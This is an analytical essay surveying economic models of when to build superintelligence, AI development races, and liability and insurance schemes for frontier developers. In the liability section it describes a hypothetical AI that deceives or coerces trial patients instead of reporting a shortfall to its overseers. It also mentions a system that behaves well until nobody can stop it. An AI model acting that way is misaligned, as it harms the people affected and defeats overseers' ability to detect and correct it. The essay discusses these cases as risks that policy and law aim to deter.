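If researchers can lower the risk from 20 to 19 per cent over the next year, the 20-year-old should want them to take the year and the other two should not. Bostrom recognizes this conflict and argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off would make the best launch date earlier, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and, in many cases, less time to wait.

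The middle row exaggerates the urgency for humanity as a whole. A constant death rate of 2.5 per cent a year gives the average person the right number of remaining years, but it spreads deaths evenly over those years, whereas most people die late in life. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is equivalent to 62 million a year, or about 0.8 per cent of the 8 billion people alive. At that rate, a year's delay is worth it for the living population if it cuts the risk by about 0.6 percentage points, less than a third of the cut required in the model. With realistic ages, the best delay would be longer, but the 97 per cent ceiling would not change.

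### Riches and longer lives

The hope of great wealth is a much weaker reason to gamble than the hope of a long life. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024), Jones compares the benefits of AI-driven growth with the risk of extinction. Jones later studied how much to spend on AI safety.

In his first model, running the AI for another year raises consumption by 10 per cent and carries a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. How long it is best to run the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number, γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction, and it is best to run the AI for 40 years. That makes people 55 times richer if they survive, but carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much satisfaction as the one before, and it is best to stop after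 4.5 years, with a total risk of 4 per cent. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, it is best not to run the AI at all, for either value of γ.

The case for taking the risk weakens as people get richer, because life becomes more valuable relative to consumption. Jones puts a year of an average American's life at about six times what that person consumes in a year. Under his first set of numbers, the risk is worth taking until the ratio reaches ten. Reaching ten takes a 55-fold rise in consumption if γ is 1, but only a 57 per cent rise if γ is 2. Poorer people would accept more risk, because extra consumption benefits them more.

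His second model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble, which raises growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year if it succeeds. He also considers what happens if AI halves the yearly risk of death, from 1 to 0.5 per cent, and so doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The highest acceptable risks are:

| γ | Faster growth only | Faster growth and halved mortality |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% |
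| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

When γ is above 1, wealth can raise satisfaction only up to a limit. With γ at 2, even immediate, infinite consumption would justify only a 7.1 per cent risk of extinction. Longer lives don't run into this limit, because each added year brings a full year's satisfaction. Jones says longer lives are "in the same units" as the risk of extinction.

That assumes people value additional years equally, which they may not. Bostrom allows for this with a curve from health economics, but in it the value of additional years falls only slowly. Without discounting, a person with his medium setting and 40 years left would accept a coin flip between dying now and living another 102 years. He acknowledges that few people would take such a coin flip to double their remaining years. If many would also refuse at 102 years, the value of additional years falls faster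 than his curve implies, and the acceptable risks are lower.

Jones leaves out the possibility that waiting or spending on safety would reduce the risk. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* (2024) includes it, and after a code correction in August 2025, its results support a pause in some cases.

### What living people care about

*Full speed ahead!*, by the mathematician Olle Häggström, is one of the angriest replies. It calls the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause" that would let Bostrom disown a reckless conclusion while publishing the case for it. Häggström fears that policymakers will take Bostrom's paper literally. He also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent, and says a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a step. Häggström is 58, so by the reasoning about age he has more to gain from haste than most people.

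In the forum discussion, Bostrom replied that philosophers often work out what follows from one view at a time, and that his older papers did the same for future generations. This is a fair defence of the method. A more serious objection is that living people want things the model leaves out, so it may misdescribe even their interests.

People want their children to outlive them. Bostrom thinks concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because grandparents might accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake while the young might want to hurry for their parents' sake. But this addresses only how long each person can wait. It doesn't account for the fact that a failed launch kills a woman's family along with her, whereas they would usually survive her if she died at 85.

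Growiec and Prettner express this difference in a formula, where m is the yearly risk of an individual's death and M is the yearly risk of human extinction. A purely selfish person multiplies the value of next year's consumption by (1 − M)(1 − m), so the two risks count equally. Someone who cares about her family line as much as about herself, in a population of constant size, multiplies it by 1 − M alone, because births make up for individual deaths but not for extinction. Curing ageing would add nothing to her family's total if the population stayed the same size, so she would accept a risk of extinction only for a better life or for protection against other dangers. Most people probably fall between these two cases, since they want their family to continue and also want to stay alive themselves.

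A participant in *Optimal timing for superintelligence* illustrates the difference with another bargain, in which killing 97 per cent of people for certain would give the remaining 3 per cent 1,400 years each. Under the simple model, this is exactly as bad as a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies. Most people would find the bargain horrifying, yet it leaves survivors who could rebuild. Jones notes the same limitation in his own model, in which a 10 per cent chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population.

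Even a little concern for future generations can delay the launch considerably. The same participant tested the timing model on people who would give up 10 per cent of their life expectancy for all future generations. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a twentieth each year, the launch under Bostrom's formula moves from about 9 years away to nearly 22, and the risk at launch drops from 32 to 16 per cent.

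It is disputed whether people care that much. Bostrom points out in the discussion that governments spend far more on current citizens than on preventing climate change or storing nuclear waste. His opponent answers that people can care less about future generations without being indifferent to extinction. Gustafsson and Kosonen's *Prudential Longtermism* cites Samuel Scheffler's claim that many people's present activities would lose value without later generations to continue them. Scheffler denies that this gives people a self-interested reason to protect those generations, but his claim suggests that the living would lose more than their remaining years if humanity ended.

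### Who would get the long life

In all of Bostrom's main models, a successful launch gives everyone a very long life. Several participants in the forum discussion doubt this, because a few powerful people might control the system and keep the life-extending treatment for themselves, or use the system to hold everyone else in a servitude worse than death. Bostrom counts a failed launch as death, so his calculations leave out outcomes worse than death.

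Suppose the treatment reaches one person in ten and the rest have their ordinary 40 years. Average life expectancy after a successful launch is then 176 years, and the highest risk worth taking falls from 97 to 77 per cent. Adding a 3 per cent discount rate lowers it to about 7 per cent. The same figures apply if everybody would receive the treatment but it has only a one-in-ten chance of working. The case for a large gamble therefore depends on people being patient and expecting a long life for themselves if the launch succeeds.

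Bostrom expects superintelligence to speed up medicine enormously. It may well do so, but nobody has yet shown that ageing can be stopped in people, and there might be ways to stop it without superintelligence. Some forum participants complained that he gives no probability to longevity medicine arriving without superintelligence and ignores cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them. He replied that progress on longevity has been slow and that few people choose cryonics, but agreed that advances in either would make a longer wait worthwhile.

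The figure of 1,400 years, which some readers called arbitrary, matters less. If safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year, cutting the figure to 200 years lowers the risk at which it is best to launch only from 19 to 15 per cent.

### Spending money and spending time

Someone who accepts Bostrom's reasoning can still want a great deal of money spent on safety. Spending and delay can both reduce the risk, but in his model, at a 20 per cent risk, a year's delay lowers the average person's chance of surviving into the new era by 2 percentage points. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding even an ordinary 2-point risk of death is worth $200,000. The $10 billion that Shulman and Thornley would spend on AI safety comes to about $30 per American. A selfish person should therefore want governments and companies to try every useful way of spending money before they ask her to wait.

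Extra funding can also make each year of delay reduce risk more. In the case with a starting risk of 50 per cent, if funding doubles the yearly cut in the remaining risk from 10 to 20 per cent, the best delay shortens from 9.4 to 7.3 years and the risk at launch drops from 19 to 10 per cent. The conflict remains for work that takes time whatever the budget, such as watching how a system behaves over many months.

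Future generations would also want the money spent, but they would be far more willing to wait. Bostrom argued in 2003 that even very long delays can, in theory, be best for them if the delays make extinction less likely. People alive today would suffer nearly all the harm from such a delay, because many of them would die before it ended.

### How fear of extinction affects patience

Growiec and Prettner argue that fear of extinction can lead people to invest less in preventing it, because someone who believes that everyone may soon die has less reason to make sacrifices for the future. If the yearly risk of extinction is 0.1 per cent, a benefit due in 50 years keeps 95 per cent of its value. If the risk is 2 per cent, it keeps 36 per cent. Caring about descendants doesn't remove this effect, because children can continue a family line after one person's death but not after extinction.

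The paper allows one exception, for people who believe that a particular measure will lower the risk. This exception is large, because lowering the risk is the purpose of prevention. The paradox mainly affects measures that people doubt, and cases where removing one danger would leave several others. The paradox is a theoretical result, and the paper does not test it against people's behaviour.

Other dangers to humanity can strengthen or weaken the case for building superintelligence, depending on whether it would remove them. With no discounting and a 1 per cent yearly risk of extinction from other causes, the highest acceptable risk from superintelligence in the simple model is 98 per cent if it would remove the other risk, but 69 per cent if it would leave that risk in place.

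### Whether longer lives would give people a stake in the far future

If people lived for centuries, some of humanity's future would also be their own. Gustafsson and Kosonen consider a person with 50 years left and suppose that an anti-ageing treatment would hold her yearly risk of death at 0.13 per cent, the American rate at about age 30. This would give her a life expectancy of about 770 years. If she has more than an 8 per cent chance of getting the treatment and having it work, most of her expected years of life lie more than a century away.

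At that rate she would have a 27 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 years and almost no chance of surviving 10,000, so she would have little selfish interest in humanity's next million years. Gustafsson and Kosonen use more speculative possibilities, such as running copies of a person's mind on computers, to extend her interest that far. Discounting would reduce her interest in the future even within her own lifetime. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, only about 4 per cent of the value of her long life would come after the first century, even if the treatment were certain to work.

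An old person who needs superintelligence to get life-extending treatment has a reason to hurry. Once she has been treated, her risk of death is like that of the 20-year-old in the table, and it makes sense for her to wait for even very small improvements in safety. Bostrom considers a case in which people become confident that medicine alone will cut the rate of age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years. A 50-year delay would then expose them to no more risk of death than a delay of less than ten years does now.

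## The case that competition overrides self-preservation

In Bostrom's models, one decision-maker chooses when to launch. In practice, several companies and states are developing powerful AI, and each has to guess what the others will do. Katja Grace argues in AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) that people who don't want humanity to go extinct may still deploy a dangerous system.

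In one of her examples, a developer must either deploy the largest model to date or try to call off the project. He believes that models become a threat to humanity at some size, but thinks there is only a 1 per cent chance that this one is dangerous. He values humanity's future highly, but less than ten times as much as his career. To him, a 1 per cent chance of losing that future is therefore less bad than losing a tenth of his career, and calling off the project might do his career more harm than that.

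The risk of dying gives the head of a large AI project little extra reason to cancel it. The $100,000 value of avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is small compared with what he could lose by cancelling. A rich executive would value his life more highly, but he would also have more money at stake.

If the developer expects a competitor to release an equally dangerous model anyway, cancelling his own would still damage his career but would barely lower the risk. He then has a reason to go ahead, even if he would have cancelled had the decision been his alone.

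### Cutting safety to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

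Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, and that all n teams choose the same safety. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning, compared with letting a rival win, is worth s × e. But the team would have won one time in n anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε. Cutting stops being worthwhile when the gain equals the loss:

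s × e / μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(e × n)

The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. It rises with the number of teams and with enmity. It falls when capability matters more, because skimping on safety then gives a team less of an advantage.

Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when teams know their own capability, or everyone's. With μ at 2, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

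| What each team knows | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

In this model, information raises the risk because a team that learns it is weak takes more chances, and a leader that sees a close rival cuts precautions to stay ahead. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity. At an enmity of 1, the risk of disaster is 20 per cent with a lead of 0.8 and 90 per cent with a lead of 0.1. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would gain by cutting its own precautions enough to overtake.

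Adding teams usually increases the danger, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take chances, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 to 1.3 per cent.

Fear of death does restrain the teams in this model. If they care nine times as much about surviving as about winning, an enmity of 0.1, the risk with five fully informed teams falls from 67 to 12 per cent.

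### How a shared catastrophe cancels out

The financial economist David Tan disputes that a greater fear of catastrophe would slow the race. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers two players racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly everything a human mind can. The prize is V, and the loser's share of it is S. Deploying costs I. The system is safe with probability π, and if it isn't, each player suffers a loss of D. The expected payoffs are

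Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A player who is sure that the rival will deploy has to compare these two. The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, appears in both, because an unsafe system kills her whoever built it. It cancels, and leading is better whenever

(1 − 2S)πV > I

Suppose that, in a one-shot version, deployment has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, leading has a cost of 10, a catastrophe means a loss of 1,000, and the loser gets no share of the prize, V. The expected loss from catastrophe is 200 whoever leads, so the expected value is 0.8V − 210 for leading and −200 for following. Leading is better than following if the prize exceeds 12.5, but its expected value is positive only if the prize exceeds 262.5. Between those two values, a player deploys at an expected loss because she expects to lose more by letting the rival go first. Tan calls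 this range the "suicide region".

Doubling the size of the catastrophe to 2,000 leaves the first threshold at 12.5 but raises the second to 512.5. A larger catastrophe therefore makes racing a worse idea without reducing either player's willingness to race.

One of Tan's two proposals for changing the payoffs is a private liability that falls only on the player who deploys an unsafe system. Because it appears only in the leader's payoff, it doesn't cancel out. A liability of twice D, or 2,000 in the example, would raise the racing threshold to 512.5. That is also the prize at which deployment starts to benefit the two players combined, since both would suffer the catastrophe. Tan concedes that nobody could put up twice the cost of global ruin, but argues that smaller sums would still deter. He would collect the money before deployment, because a catastrophe might leave no one to collect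 it.

His other remedy is prize sharing, which gives the losers of a technology race part of the winner's gains. The loser would need 48.8 per cent of the prize to raise the threshold to the same 512.5. Smaller shares raise it surprisingly little, from 12.5 to 25 with a share of 25 per cent and to 62.5 with a share of 40 per cent, because the winner still takes the larger part and the cost of deploying is small.

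Tan predicts that a smaller AI disaster, or "warning shot", will not stop the race by itself, though many people expect it to frighten everyone into cooperating. The disaster may convince the players that D, the loss from a catastrophe, is larger than they thought, but D has cancelled out of their decision. A warning shot could even speed them up if each trusts her own precautions more than her rival's. Suppose a player thinks that her system would be safe with 80 per cent probability and her rival's with 75. By her estimate, going first cuts the expected loss from catastrophe by 50, which is more than the cost of deploying, so she would race even if the prize were zero. Tan calls this 50 the "saviour premium". The premium doubles if D doubles, so the people most worried about catastrophe may have the strongest reason to hurry.

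He concedes that a disaster would help if it led governments to impose liability or prize sharing. It might also persuade both players to wait, but his equations don't account for that.

### Whether waiting lowers the risk

The cancellation holds only if a rival will deploy an equally dangerous system just as soon, whatever the player does. This is hard to accept given Tan's own formula for safety. He assumes that π rises with the time spent on safety research, so any delay in deployment by a player makes a catastrophe less likely. But he compares leading and following at the same moment, which leaves out any benefit from delay.

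Suppose instead that if she holds back, there is some chance that the rival does too and nobody deploys. Her expected loss from waiting is then smaller than 200, and she needs a larger prize to make racing worthwhile:

| Chance that the rival also holds back | Racing threshold if the catastrophe costs 1,000 | If it costs 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 5% | 25 | 37.5 |
| 50% | 137.5 | 262.5 |
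| 100% | 262.5 | 512.5 |

The size of the catastrophe matters in every row except the top one. For a catastrophe with a loss of 100,000, even a 1 per cent chance that the rival holds back puts the threshold at 262.5. Tan's result is right for a player who is certain that the rival will go ahead, but it doesn't rule out fear of catastrophe deterring a player who has doubts.

The bottom row shows that a mutual pause would also hold in the suicide region, at the same prizes for which Tan's players race to ruin, if both sides believed in it. With a prize of 100, a player who trusts her rival to wait gets 0 by waiting and −130 by deploying, so she waits. Doubling the loss from the catastrophe widens this range of prizes too.

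Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, make this the centre of their model. Two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one. The first to reach AGI gets A and the other gets B, and if either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added danger. If only one accelerates, the slower country still finishes first with probability x, which is below one half. Accelerating against a slower rival therefore raises a country's expected reward by

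(0.5 − x)(A − B)

If this gain is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, they are in a coordination game, in which each side prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to do so. With A at 100, B at 20 and x at 0.25, the gain is 20, and one country's expected payoffs are:

| Danger and own choice | Rival keeps to baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| c = 10, baseline | 60 | 30 |
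| c = 10, accelerate | 70 | 50 |
| c = 30, baseline | 60 | 10 |
| c = 30, accelerate | 50 | 30 |

If the rival accelerates, accelerating is better by 20 at either level of danger, the same cancellation as in Tan's model, but if the rival keeps to the baseline, the greater danger makes restraint the better choice. In both models, then, accelerating is the better response to a rival who races, and the dispute is over whether to expect the rival to race.

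Tan replies that the RAND model describes countries before a race begins, whereas in his own model the race is under way and each player assumes the other will accelerate. That may be what some governments and companies believe, but beliefs can change. Abraham and colleagues accept that either country would accelerate if it expected the other to, so their hope is verification, which would let each side prove that it was keeping its word.

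They also consider countries that choose again each round until AGI arrives, earning money from ordinary AI in the meantime. If AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, the threat of ending restraint for good can keep both at the baseline, even in a prisoner's dilemma, provided they earn more from ordinary AI when both are restrained than when both race. This threat weakens as AGI gets closer, because fewer rounds remain in which to carry it out. Tan likewise thinks monitoring would calm the players while AGI is far off, but could set off a sprint when one sees that the other is about to finish.

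*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that may not be evenly matched. Racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, and a state can lose more from losing control than it would gain from winning. If both states perceive the potential harm as great enough, they pause out of self-interest. If they perceive it as smaller, closely matched states tend to race because a little less caution could decide the outcome. A state far ahead may prefer to pause, but this can tempt the other to race by giving it a chance to catch up. Roussel and colleagues cite polls and experts' open letters as signs that people are taking the danger more seriously, but these are weak evidence of how the few officials who would make the decision see it.

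*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) has the most hopeful result for companies. It models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate. The danger begins when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, and it grows with the gap. A disaster ends both firms' profits. If the danger is low, only racing is stable. If it is moderate, the firms may settle into either racing or keeping pace with safety research. If it is high, racing is no longer stable.

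In this model, a firm that pauses does lower the risk. Its rival is then alone in front and has a reason to stop too, because it also wants to avoid disaster. This works partly because the race has no finishing line. The firm behind keeps earning profits, so it loses much less by waiting than Tan's follower does. The model therefore fits companies that sell one product after another better than it fits a contest for permanent dominance.

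Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide their newest systems for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before anyone responds. Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, find that more information usually increases the danger. Teams in their model choose only once, so learning that a rival is close only gives them a reason to cut precautions. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model choose repeatedly, so they can use the same information to catch a cheat and respond.

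### Whether more competitors make the race more dangerous

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), a University of Chicago study, examines how the number of competing firms affects risk. In its model, each firm divides its resources between safety and speed, which improves its chance of being first. When the industry's resources are split among more firms, more of them go to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative.

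In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it competed, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This is close to Tan's reasoning, but in Dziuda's account a firm can influence its rivals. If one firm credibly commits to moving more slowly and spending more on safety, the others slow down too, and all of them can end up better off.

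Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the critical number of firms. Below it, more resources also make AGI safer when it comes, because firms put enough of the extra money into safety, but above it they make AGI more dangerous. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. A cautious public project could also help by encouraging private firms to take more care.

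*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025), an earlier paper by one of the three economists, reached a different conclusion about the number of players. In its model, each player decides how far to restrain its own technology, and the least restrained technology sets the risk for everyone. A player who is more careful than the most reckless rival lowers its own chance of winning without making anybody safer. All the players therefore end up equally reckless, and how reckless they are depends only on the player who most wants to win.

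Suppose that everyone considers a catastrophe ten times as bad as winning is good. Polborn's formula gives these risks of catastrophe for the safest stable outcome:

| Odds that a technology 10% stronger gives against one rival | 2 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|
| About 4 to 3 | 6.7% | 4.5% |
| About 17 to 1 | 42% | 32% |

In this example, a player with no rivals would take no risk. The same player would accept a 42 per cent chance of catastrophe when facing one rival in a contest that a small advantage decides. Adding players lowers the risk because a slightly stronger technology is less likely to beat several opponents than one.

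The two models give different results for adding a third or fourth competitor because their assumptions differ. In the Chicago study, extra firms divide a fixed pool of resources, while in Polborn's earlier paper the only disadvantage of restraint is a weaker position in the contest. Neither model gives much reason to expect that splitting up a single cautious developer would make anyone safer.

### The most optimistic developer

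Developers also differ in how dangerous they think a system is. If any one of them can deploy it alone, the decision falls to whoever is most confident that it is safe. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Suppose deploying a system would be a mistake, and each developer has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one of them deploys it is 41 per cent with five developers and 65 per cent with ten. Real developers read the same research and hire one another's staff, so their errors are not independent, and the risk would rise more slowly as the number of developers grew.

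The unilateralist's curse could trap even developers who cared only about humanity. Rivalry makes it worse, because one optimist who moves first gives everyone else a reason to follow. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the same problem and adds that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was to fall behind a rival. If a system is beneficial, however, several independent developers are an advantage, because one overcautious person cannot block it.

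Polborn describes an earlier race whose participants judged the danger themselves. In 1942 Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, heard that the bomb might make the oceans explode. He wrote in his memoir that it was better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. By one account, he later set a limit on the risk of about three chances in a million, and the project continued when the calculated risk was slightly lower.

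Polborn calls such precision "pure fantasy", because the main danger was that the physicists had the wrong theory. An early hydrogen bomb was two and a half times as powerful as its designers calculated, because they misjudged how one form of lithium would behave. Compton's colleagues turned out to be right about the oceans and the atmosphere. His limit suggests that even people in a wartime race may refuse some risks, but the same people judged whether the bomb met that limit.

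### Whether developers race because they think the risk is low

A simpler explanation for the race is that developers think the danger is small and the benefits are large. If a player in Tan's example puts the chance of safety at 99 per cent instead of 80, deploying has a positive expected value for any prize above about 20. With a prize of 100, she would deploy even without rivals.

A developer's decision to deploy doesn't show whether competition or optimism about the risk explains it. Her response to an offer of a joint pause that everyone could verify would be more revealing. She would accept if she felt trapped by competition and decline if she thought the risk was low.

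What the heads of AI companies say about the risk doesn't fit pure optimism. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2026), a forum post by a philosophy teacher, notes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have put the chance of disaster at 10 per cent or more. Sam Altman of OpenAI has said it is "not zero", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that it is probably not negligible. In the post's model, a mutual pause is stable if the chance of doom exceeds

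W/(W + D)

where W is the value of winning and D is the loss from doom. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 per cent.

One commenter objected that a leader may expect superintelligence to save him from ageing, which would greatly increase the value of winning. This applies Bostrom's argument about long lives to the decision-makers. If winning is as good as doom is bad, the threshold rises to 50 per cent, and a leader who puts the risk at 10 per cent would rather build than pause even if he trusted his rivals completely.

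There is some evidence that company leaders would welcome a joint slowdown. Fudenberg and Koh report that in September 2026 Amodei called for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up, and that Altman, Hassabis and Musk soon supported him. Critics suspect that government intervention would mainly protect the established firms. Bueno de Mesquita offers a less cynical explanation, also based on self-interest, which is that common rules relieve each firm of the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. But until somebody organizes a joint slowdown, a company gives up little by supporting one.

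Competition and optimism probably both contribute to racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing is often a mistake even on selfish grounds, because the racers underestimate the danger and overestimate what they would gain by winning. If so, better evidence could slow some developers without any change in their payoffs. A developer who already thinks the risk is serious, and races only because others do, needs assurance that the others will stop too.

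## The case for making developers pay for risk through liability and insurance

A company that expects to pay for all the harm it causes has a selfish reason to prevent that harm. It will spend a dollar on safety whenever doing so saves more than a dollar in expected damages, and the public has no reason to want it to spend less. Some lawyers and economists would use this incentive to restrain frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models. Tan's model suggests that this incentive could work even when developers are racing each other, if the penalty falls only on whoever deploys an unsafe system.

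### Why ordinary lawsuits fail for the worst harms

If each life is valued at $10 million, a one-in-10,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people is an expected loss of $8 trillion. No court could make a developer pay any of it, because a suit for damages requires an injury, and this injury would leave nobody alive to sue.

Even if the courts still work after a disaster, lawsuits deter too little, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, the legal economist Shavell (1986) studied firms and people who are judgment-proof, meaning they cannot pay the damages they might owe and so are not deterred by them. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that would make him liable for $100,000 the same as one that would make him liable for $30,000. His larger example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets deciding whether to build a nuclear plant that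 could cause billions of dollars in losses.

Suppose a nuclear meltdown would cause $5 billion in harm, but the utility would pay only $100 million of that in damages. A precaution that lowers the chance of a meltdown from 0.2 to 0.1 per cent would prevent $5 million of expected harm but save the utility only $100,000, so the utility won't pay more than that for it. The utility may also build a plant whose total costs exceed its benefits, because without the precaution the plant does $10 million of expected harm to others but costs the utility only $200,000 in expected damages.

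The problem is milder under a negligence rule, where a firm that took proper care owes nothing. The utility then avoids the whole $200,000 by taking the precaution, so it would pay up to twice as much for it. But courts have to know what proper care is, and the law professor Gabriel Weil doubts that they will for AI. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he explains that an injured person has to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and that under current American law "don't build the system" does not count as one.

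Weil prefers strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless. American courts already apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger as examples. Strict liability makes it easier for plaintiffs to win a case, but it doesn't increase the amount a company is able to pay.

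### Damages for accidents that reveal a larger risk

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes making AI developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. A developer would pay punitive damages, on top of compensation, after a smaller accident that revealed the larger danger.

Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces some instead of telling its overseers about the shortfall. Several fall ill and sue. Their injuries are ordinary, but a system willing to do this might have done something far worse. If training and deploying the system carried a one-in-a-million risk of human extinction, Weil would add a millionth of the value of all human lives to the damages the developer owes, which comes to $80 billion at $10 million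 a life.

This is enough only if such an accident was certain. Suppose instead that the expected uncompensable loss is $1 billion and the chance of a revealing accident is 1 per cent. The developer pays nothing 99 times in 100, so it must pay $100 billion the remaining time for its expected payment to equal the harm.

Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* has a formula for the share that one injured person would receive:

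S = N × (Cp / Ct) × (Ep / Ea)

N is the expected harm that no court could compensate. Cp is the plaintiff's ordinary compensation, and Ct is the total compensable harm the developer should have expected to cause. The last fraction measures how closely this injury is tied to the larger danger. Ep is 1 if precautions that halve the plaintiff's risk would also halve the risk of catastrophe, and 0.2 if they would reduce the risk of catastrophe by only a tenth. Ea is the average of Ep across all compensable injuries. A patient whom the system deceived might therefore receive five times as much as a patient with the same illness whose dose the system misread.

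The size of the award depends heavily on Ct. Weil suggests that a jury could add up the harm the system has actually done, because the developer would withdraw the system after the accident. In the example, this would reduce the total from $100 billion to $1 billion, and the developer's expected payment from $1 billion to $10 million. For the incentive to work, the jury has to estimate how likely the accident was beforehand and how likely the catastrophe was.

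Weil would base N on tests of the model. Experts would list the ways the model could cause a catastrophe, then estimate for each the chance that the model is capable of it and the chance that a capable model would do it. If those chances are 10 per cent and one in 100,000, the risk is one in a million. Few tests can measure a tendency that appears once in 100,000 cases, so the second estimate would be mostly judgement. If experts' estimates of the total risk ranged from one in 10 million to one in 100,000, N would range from $8 billion to $800 billion. Weil would let the jury choose any figure that a reasonable person could have reached with the information the developer had.

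Despite this imprecision, the formula rewards the right precautions. If a precaution halves both the risk of catastrophe and the chance of a revealing accident, the damages stay at $100 billion but become half as likely, so the developer saves an expected $500 million. If it halves only the chance of a revealing accident, the damages double, so the developer saves nothing in punitive damages. But a developer that prevents revealing accidents altogether pays no punitive damages, however high the remaining risk of catastrophe.

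Weil accepts that his scheme would not work well if developers expected few such accidents. A system that behaved well until nobody could stop it would cause none. Even when revealing accidents do happen, rare ones bring back the problem of firms that can't pay. For an uncompensable loss of $1 billion and a developer worth $100 billion, the figures are:

| Chance of a revealing accident | Punitive damages needed | What the developer expects to pay |
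|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| 1% | $100 billion | $1 billion |
| 0.1% | $1 trillion | $100 million |
| 0.01% | $10 trillion | $10 million |

Weil would therefore also require developers to carry insurance, in amounts that rise with the capabilities of their systems.

American law would have to change first. Punitive damages now require malice or recklessness, and no court has based them on a disaster that didn't happen. Weil thinks judges have the power to make these changes but legislatures are more likely to. With a statute, developers would also know the rule before the first accident, whereas a court can announce one only after someone has been hurt and has sued.

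### Charging for the risk in advance

Governments could also require a developer to post a bond before deployment, which it would forfeit if its system caused serious harm. This avoids having to collect from a bankrupt company, but it keeps out firms that are short of money as well as firms that are dangerous. Shavell (2005) notes that any minimum asset requirement has this drawback in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*.

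Catastrophe bonds let investors put up the money to cover losses from an AI catastrophe. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes a version in which a developer sets up a separate legal entity, investors buy its bonds, and the entity holds their money in safe assets. The developer pays the investors regular interest, much like an insurance premium. If a defined AI catastrophe occurs, the investors lose their money, which goes towards the losses. If investors put the yearly chance of this at 1 per cent, a $1 billion bond would cost the developer at least $10 million a year. The developer could save $5 million a year by convincing them that the chance was half as large. Regulators could require a minimum amount of this cover as a licence condition.

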